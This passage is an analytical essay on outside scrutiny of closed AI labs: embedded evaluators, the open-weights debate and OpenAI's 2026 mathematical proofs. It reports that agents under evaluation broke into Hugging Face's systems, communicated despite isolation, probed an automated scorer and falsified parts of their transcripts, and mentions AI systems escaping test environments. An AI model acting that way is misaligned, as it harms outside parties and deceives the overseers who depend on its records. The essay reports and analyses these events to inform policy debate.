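Prevented harm is even harder to see. No known attack has used the H5N1 papers, but that is weak evidence about a small risk of a very large disaster. If publication had added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 98.6% chance of getting through 14 years without one. A period without known harm is stronger evidence against frequent harm, such as a flood of spam, than against a rare pandemic.

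A better study would start with a complete list of manuscripts that reviewers had flagged as dangerous, including those published in full, and follow what happened to each. Researchers would learn more about what is typically lost through caution, but they would still have to estimate the harm it prevented.

### Outside critics of closed models

The leading AI companies keep the weights of their best models closed indefinitely, so critics often depend on terms the companies set. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of hacking skills. The incident tested whether criticism was still possible under such terms.

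*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and its staff answered their questions.

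Critics with limited access reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their evidence suggested that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI had good reason to dislike much of this account, so the critics' limited access did not stop them from publishing serious criticism.

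The investigators needed the record of the process to learn these facts. With only the model's weights, a stranger could have tested whether similar agents tended to cheat, but couldn't have learned what 1,200 particular agents did in July. Even the record had faults, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

The narrow scope limited what the investigators could judge. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed the emphasis and tone. They were free to say whether important information was missing, and said none was, except where the report noted it.

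METR and Redwood accepted tighter publication terms for a separate pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers of the summary could not tell how much the redactions mattered. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

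### The pledges to host evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, saying the evaluators would have "employee-like access". The two companies then negotiated the details with the evaluators they had chosen.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, but that Anthropic became more open during the talks. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out many of the terms of OpenAI's agreements.

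| Arrangement | People and time | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Three researchers, six days | Transcripts, and answers from staff | Findings after redaction, with a statement on whether anything important is missing |
| Summer pilot at OpenAI | Two researchers, three weeks | Internal code and documents, and some technical staff | A broad summary, without independently disclosing redactions |
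| METR at Anthropic | Six METR employees | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Findings that Anthropic can't veto, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo can explain |
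| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks at first | Selected models and OpenAI's tests of their behaviour | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to independent criticism, because the company has given up its veto and METR can tell readers when it disagrees with a redaction. However, Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that helped with ReproBAIT, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access later.

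The rules at OpenAI drew more criticism. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes further limits. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". Evaluators can't ask for a document they don't know exists, so under these limits they could miss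 a problem even if OpenAI answered every direct question honestly.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The company has a legitimate interest in preventing leaks, since a person who sees its training methods could take them to a rival. But OpenAI could let an evaluator hear a secret and forbid them to publish it, so confidentiality is a weak reason for the company to choose whom the evaluator may talk to.

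Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI said that the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. According to Zvi, the stated grounds for the firings involved improper sharing of information during outside safety work. The researchers may be biased against OpenAI, but they knew how it dealt with evaluators. Justified or not, the firings could discourage other employees from speaking freely to an assessor.

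The assignments are also narrow. METR will examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings. Zvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. If he is right, the programme does more to check technical claims than to hold the company to account.

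Neither company lets an independent body choose its critics, so both arrangements fall short of Longino's equality condition. The chosen evaluators are respected and may be very critical, but they know that the company decides whether to invite them back.

### What a serious audit needs

Before these pledges, Casper and colleagues had made the case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that auditors learn too little by sending a model questions and reading its answers, because the model might behave badly on a question they didn't try. With the weights, auditors can search for such failures more efficiently, examine the model's internal workings, and retrain it to see whether a dangerous ability is hidden or easy to restore.

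Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see information from outside the model, such as its training data, documentation and the company's own test results. This would help them decide where to look. For example, an auditor who knew that a company had trained a model to refuse a list of questions could concentrate on similar questions that were not on the list.

METR asked for much the same after the Hugging Face incident. According to The Decoder, it said investigators would need to run all the models involved, recreate similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For the most thorough investigation, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. Such an experiment can identify a cause, but it could be very expensive for a large model.

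An auditor could do all of this without public weights. They could work under supervision on the company's computers, as METR and Redwood did during the summer pilot, with permission to run experiments on the model itself. This would keep much of the protection against misuse, though each additional person with access makes a leak somewhat more likely.

Public weights also don't provide everything an auditor needs, and Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for fully open-source models for science and society. An auditor inside a closed company may learn more about its internal incidents or its reasons for releasing a model than many people who download an open-weight model can learn about its developer's.

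Those thousand people have a different advantage in that nobody chose them and they can publish without permission. Closed weights therefore still allow good criticism of particular claims, but they make it much harder for unexpected critics to appear.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, technology companies published a letter opposing restrictions on open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led the letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text and reports more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Meta, Google and OpenAI.

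The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and give customers control over their own systems. They accept that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that closed models also carry risks, because intruders can steal from the companies that hold them and the models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They also argue that letting many people examine a model helps them find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use.

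Hugging Face's experience supports the argument about defenders. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, the guardrails on a commercial provider's model blocked the company's work, so it turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. This is a drawback of closed access, although a provider could also have avoided it by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version.

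Many of the signatories had something to gain. Open-weight models could increase chip sales by spreading AI more widely, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Fortune*. The letter does not commit any company to release a model, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep their best weights closed. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of what the companies think is safe, though this doesn't make the letter's arguments wrong.

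Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals or hostile governments.

Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop companies from copying American models on a large scale by training on their outputs. He disagreed with the letter mainly about safety, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus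 quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, does not believe Amodei's concern is sincere. In November 2025 he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open models (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). A year later, according to NDTV (2026), he said Amodei had exaggerated the dangers since GPT-2 to make open models illegal and "stay in control". He compared this to the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing in Arabic script, though NDTV adds that historians have questioned some accounts of those restrictions.

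Amodei's public statements don't fit the literal accusation well. He has explicitly opposed a ban, and NDTV reports that he told the US Senate in 2023 that open-source AI was beneficial in most scientific fields and that the risks from the open models of the time were relatively limited. But LeCun is reasonable to worry about the effect of mandatory tests. If a closed model could help make a weapon, its company can add filters, watch for misuse and withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on any of these, so the same test could keep an open model off the market while allowing a closed one. Amodei doesn't say in his statement how dangerous a model would have to be to fail.

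Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has long opposed releasing the weights of the largest models. He has compared it to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. He argues that the main obstacle to misusing a large model is the expense of training it, just as the main obstacle to building a bomb is obtaining the fissile material, and that people who receive the weights can skip this step and cheaply adapt the model to harmful purposes.

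Not all of Hinton's more recent warnings support keeping models closed. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that at a conference in August 2026 he described AI systems that had escaped their test environments as "scary". Those escapes happened at companies that keep their best weights closed. Withholding the weights can keep a criminal from altering a model, but it doesn't stop the model from misbehaving while its developer is running it.

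In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the public debate shallow. Anthropic sells access to closed models, Nvidia sells chips, and LeCun has spent years defending open research. Since each side can attribute the other's views to self-interest, accusations about motive are unlikely to settle anything.

Despite their rhetoric, the two sides both oppose a general ban, recognise that released weights can't be recalled, and see benefits in open models that are not dangerous. They disagree mainly about how often attackers gain more than defenders, and about whether restricting American models would achieve much when foreign ones are close behind. NDTV cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which puts the gap between leading open and closed models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

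Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the kind of misuse, because defenders can often patch software quickly but have no comparable remedy in biology. Amodei's proposed tests could show what a model lets an attacker do, but not how much it helps defenders. To compare the two, researchers would also need to give the same model to people working on detection, vaccines or software repairs and measure how much faster they made progress.

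## The case of OpenAI's mathematical results in 2026

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had solved several famous problems in mathematics and physics, along with hundreds of lesser-known ones. It published some proofs with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and others without one. It initially gave one proof only to five physicists. Mathematicians could do different things with each release, so comparing the releases is a rough test of what each component is useful for.

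| Date in 2026 | What became public | What stayed private | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes paper, Lean proof, outline of the process | Model, prompts, training data | Check the theorem, study the argument, compare the two versions |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts, some with Lean proofs | Model, most of the record of the process | Read everything, but check only part of it by computer |
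| 26 October | Announcement of the Yang–Mills result | Manuscript, Lean proof, model | Little beyond asking for the proof |
| 10 November | Yang–Mills Lean proof | Manuscript, model | Check the theorem and read exactly what it states |
| Later in November | Yang–Mills manuscript | Model | Study the argument and compare it with the Lean proof |

### How Lean checks a proof

To check a theorem in Lean, someone writes the theorem as a formal statement and its proof as code. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) and theorems it has already accepted. Authors can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step, so a careful reviewer also looks for these gaps and for extra axioms.

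Anyone who has the code can run this check without the model that found the proof, or even the paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls the Lean version the most important part of the September release, because nobody had to take the company's word for the mathematics.

Someone has to read the formal statement to check that it matches the claim. Suppose a company claims to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its formal statement covers only even numbers up to a million. Lean would accept a correct proof of that statement, but the conjecture would remain open. SiliconANGLE (2026) raised this issue about ten results that OpenAI had announced with Lean proofs that summer. Mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem and judge whether the result mattered.

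### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth force acts on the fluid, a case that the official problem allows. About 10,000 AI agents worked in the group that found the proof. OpenAI said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress and did not intend to claim the prize. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model that the company had already begun to release, wrote and verified a Lean version of the proof in 17 hours.

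Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean version doesn't match the paper. They illustrate the problem with a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and at x = 0 the faulty one gives −1 instead of 1. The model used the correct factorisation instead, so Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the faulty proof was sound.

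They found similar differences in OpenAI's files. For one step, the paper claims that a solution can be controlled using four more derivatives (rates of change) of the input than of the output. The Lean version uses five, so it proves a weaker claim. Elsewhere, the two versions give different formulas for the effect of pressure and reach them by different arguments.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. OpenAI had described the code as formalising the paper's results, which it could do with a different argument from the paper's. But no computer has checked the paper's argument, so the paper needs the same review as any other.

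Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That claim covers all possible texts, but people can still compare one paper with one set of code. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the step with the extra derivatives, it identified the difference in less than four minutes. This comparison was possible only because both the paper and the code were public.

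### The 722 manuscripts

Many mathematicians thought the September announcement was rushed. Twenty-seven winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a letter objecting that AI companies were using open problems to measure their models. OpenAI then announced an independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members take no money from OpenAI and can publish advice the company hasn't asked for, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite*. One of them, Martin Hairer, warned that AI laboratories would try to use whatever the group said for publicity.

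The group published its recommendations on 29 September. *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) quotes its opening request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If companies continued, the group wanted them to release details of how they obtained their results. The Indian Express reports that the group feared a two-tier system in which the laboratories would get ahead of the rest of mathematics.

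A week later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of related results. It had consulted AGMAI about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

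The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Zvi reports that none of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

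These corrections affected about 2% of the manuscripts, but the true error rate is probably higher because nobody could have read them all in a day. Even at a week per manuscript, one referee would need about 14 years to check them all. Zvi argues that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so they would have reported more if errors were common. This argument is fairly strong for the famous problems, but weaker for obscure ones that few people can assess.

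Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. That would have avoided the three withdrawals, though specialists would have waited longer for proofs they could have checked by reading. OpenAI could instead have published everything at once and drawn attention only to the checked results.

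Readers also disagreed about whether they could follow the text. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he saw cited other people's work better than before. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Publishing a manuscript therefore did not always make its argument understandable, even to experts.

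The Association for Human Mathematics called the release of so many files "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so they would probably have opposed a smaller release too. But the number of files did make criticism harder, and OpenAI could have reduced this problem by releasing the results more gradually.

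OpenAI released little information about how the results were produced. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The company also released estimates of the computing power used and summaries of some of the model's reasoning. It reportedly did not publish the prompts, although Zvi quotes a line from one telling the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

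Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without that list, outsiders can't tell how many of the remaining problems the model couldn't solve, how many it answered with false proofs, and how many had solutions too minor to publish. They also can't tell whether it did much better in some fields than in others. The list would be short compared with the manuscripts, and releasing it seems unlikely to cause harm.

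### The secret Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Millennium Prize problem about it requires proving that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a proof of existence. It said that its models had written the proof on 9 September, and that it had postponed the release until the Lean version was complete, which happened on 16 October.

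According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI handled three sets of results differently that day. It published the mathematical results directly. It published the model's output for a computer science result and asked an outside group of experts to explain it. It let an outside group decide when to release the physics results.

That group was a committee of five physicists led by David Gross. Hindustan Times reports that before releasing the 1,147-page manuscript, they "would like to be convinced that it is correct". AGMAI called for its immediate release. Woit, who writes about mathematics and physics at Columbia University, complained that he could not tell from the announcement exactly what OpenAI claimed to have proved.

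On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied and released the Lean proof, which has about a million lines of code. According to Mint, the physicists had checked that the formal statement corresponded to the problem. They said they did "not claim to fully understand" the manuscript. Lean can thus give experts good reason to believe a theorem when they can't yet explain why it is true.

Once the Lean proof was public, Woit argued that OpenAI had overstated its result. The official description of the prize problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes certain properties of the theory, such as a mass gap. Woit thought OpenAI's proof was of this kind. The committee judged that the model had solved the existence part, and one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, had written the official description with the physicist Edward Witten. Rerunning the code can't settle this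 disagreement, because it is about what should count as a solution.

Witten, who is also a member of AGMAI, called the proof a "very important milestone" but didn't expect it to change how physicists work. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thought ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He guessed that a proof of the mass gap was still far off. His assessment is compatible with the view that the result is important but the announcement made it sound closer to the full prize than it was.

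The committee released the manuscript later in November, after more criticism. It said OpenAI had brought it an important claim that it had neither expected nor requested, and that it had felt responsible for checking the material before distributing it. It compared this to moderators screening submissions to a preprint server. A critic replied that such moderators don't post a paper's title and abstract while withholding the paper. Woit similarly objected that the public had heard OpenAI's claim for a month while nobody outside could challenge it.

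The committee's concern about error was reasonable, especially since the manuscript also covers theories for which OpenAI had not reported a finished Lean version. OpenAI had presented one of these theories as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. Woit said it was not one because it has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. He had suspected this since October but could not confirm it until the manuscript came out.

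The concern about error gave the committee little reason to keep the Yang–Mills proof itself secret. The Lean version was finished before the announcement, so the main thing left to check was whether its formal statement matched the claim. OpenAI could have published the definitions and the formal statement on 26 October, and outsiders could then have raised Woit's objection two weeks earlier. The experts checked the computer science result while everyone else could read the same material, which suggests that careful checking didn't require secrecy.

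After 10 November, withholding the manuscript achieved even less. Woit reported that within hours of the code's release, people had begun using AI agents to write explanations from it. Withholding the manuscript now mainly kept outsiders from comparing it with the Lean proof, the kind of comparison that had exposed the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes files. OpenAI had also chosen the committee, so the arrangement didn't meet Longino's condition that critics have access on terms the authors don't control.

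### Credit and the demand for prompts

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether its ideas are borrowed. One of the ten results that OpenAI announced in the summer concerned how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with many dimensions. Scientific American reports that its proof relied on an argument that the model presented as its own, but that a mathematician named Miller had published with a collaborator in 2016.

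The dispute over Navier–Stokes was harder to resolve. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked in the same area for a year with help from AI. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Alpöge. It recognised the pair's priority on a related problem about fluids without viscosity. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed the general approach.

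Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on the pair's sessions in Codex, an OpenAI tool they had put their drafts into. He says he got no answer but isn't accusing anyone, Smithsonian Magazine reports. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

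A search of the training data might settle the question. OpenAI could hardly publish data that may include other customers' conversations, but it could let an independent auditor look for the pair's drafts. Managed access could therefore work well for settling questions of credit, as long as the auditor could publish the answer.

In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit says he thinks mathematicians should adopt a rule from experimental science, so that anyone who uses AI agents to get a result must explain exactly how they did it. For Navier–Stokes, he wanted to know which agents and training data OpenAI used, what prompts it gave them, and when. He accepts that mathematicians rarely need such details to check a proof, but they do need them to adopt the method, settle priority and judge how much people contributed, since a proof that came from a prompt such as "solve problem X" may deserve different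 treatment from one that came from a person's insight.

OpenAI had disclosed some of the process. Its September statement describes how it divided the agents into groups, assigned them different versions of the problem and passed useful ideas between them. OpenAI also offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts, so it evidently did not consider them too sensitive for outsiders to see. The statement included neither the prompts nor the 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged while solving the problem. Few people would read that many messages, but the prompts would be much shorter.

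Publishing the prompts would do more to help people assign credit than to help them use the method. Woit cites an estimate that OpenAI devoted resources worth more than $10 million to Navier–Stokes. A mathematician at a small university could learn from the prompts how much guidance the agents received. Repeating the work would also require the model and the money, so for that purpose, sharing the prompts can't be separated from sharing the model.

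In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour about someone's project can now trigger a huge AI effort to finish it first. He worried that researchers might respond by no longer telling others about promising directions. Heesen's model of scientific credit only partly addresses this worry. In the model, scientists have a reason to publish finished stages of a project, but a promising direction may earn no credit until someone has done much more work.

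### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had set out standards for such cases before OpenAI's September announcement. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello et al., 2026) states that proofs should provide certainty and an understanding of why a conclusion is true. It accepts that a proof may be extremely long, but states that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand it. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

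This standard would let a company keep its model private if it published a proof that people could follow without the model. A Lean proof alone would not meet the standard if nobody could understand it, even if it gave certainty. Alper and colleagues suggest that journals and professional societies might require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI-generated work, and formal checking where appropriate. They also ask mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to search for earlier work that deserves credit.

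Jim Portegies, who convened the working group that wrote the declaration, has complained that companies often keep important details private. According to Scientific American, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three difficult competition problems, but it took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

The declaration supports part of what the Yang–Mills committee did, because it mentions outside review before submission as one possible safeguard. But Alper and colleagues object to companies announcing results through press releases before experts have the information they need to evaluate them. If OpenAI had said nothing until the committee finished, outsiders would have had no public claim to challenge, but other mathematicians might have spent those weeks on a problem OpenAI had already solved.

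### Proofs and other kinds of research

The parties who withheld the Yang–Mills proof feared that it was wrong, and none of them suggested that it could help someone do harm. Critics could therefore ask for more disclosure without making anyone less safe. Some mathematics, however, could help people do harm. If a model found a fast way to break common encryption, attackers could use a Lean proof to confirm that the method was correct, and the discoverers would have good reason to warn the people who maintain the encryption before publishing anything.

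Proofs are also unusually easy to separate from the tools that produced them, because a complete proof contains all the evidence for its theorem. Readers of a drug trial, by contrast, have to trust the data or repeat the trial, and checking a claim about how a closed model behaves requires access to the model. The case therefore does little to justify a laboratory withholding its model while asking outsiders to accept its account of the model's safety.

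OpenAI also presented the proofs as evidence of how capable its AI had become. The strength of that evidence depends on how much help people gave the model, how often it failed and who chose the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the more specialised questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that the company did not answer Scientific American's question about this. Mathematicians could test the model's ability without a copy of it, for example by choosing new problems and having an independent observer record every prompt, solution and failure.
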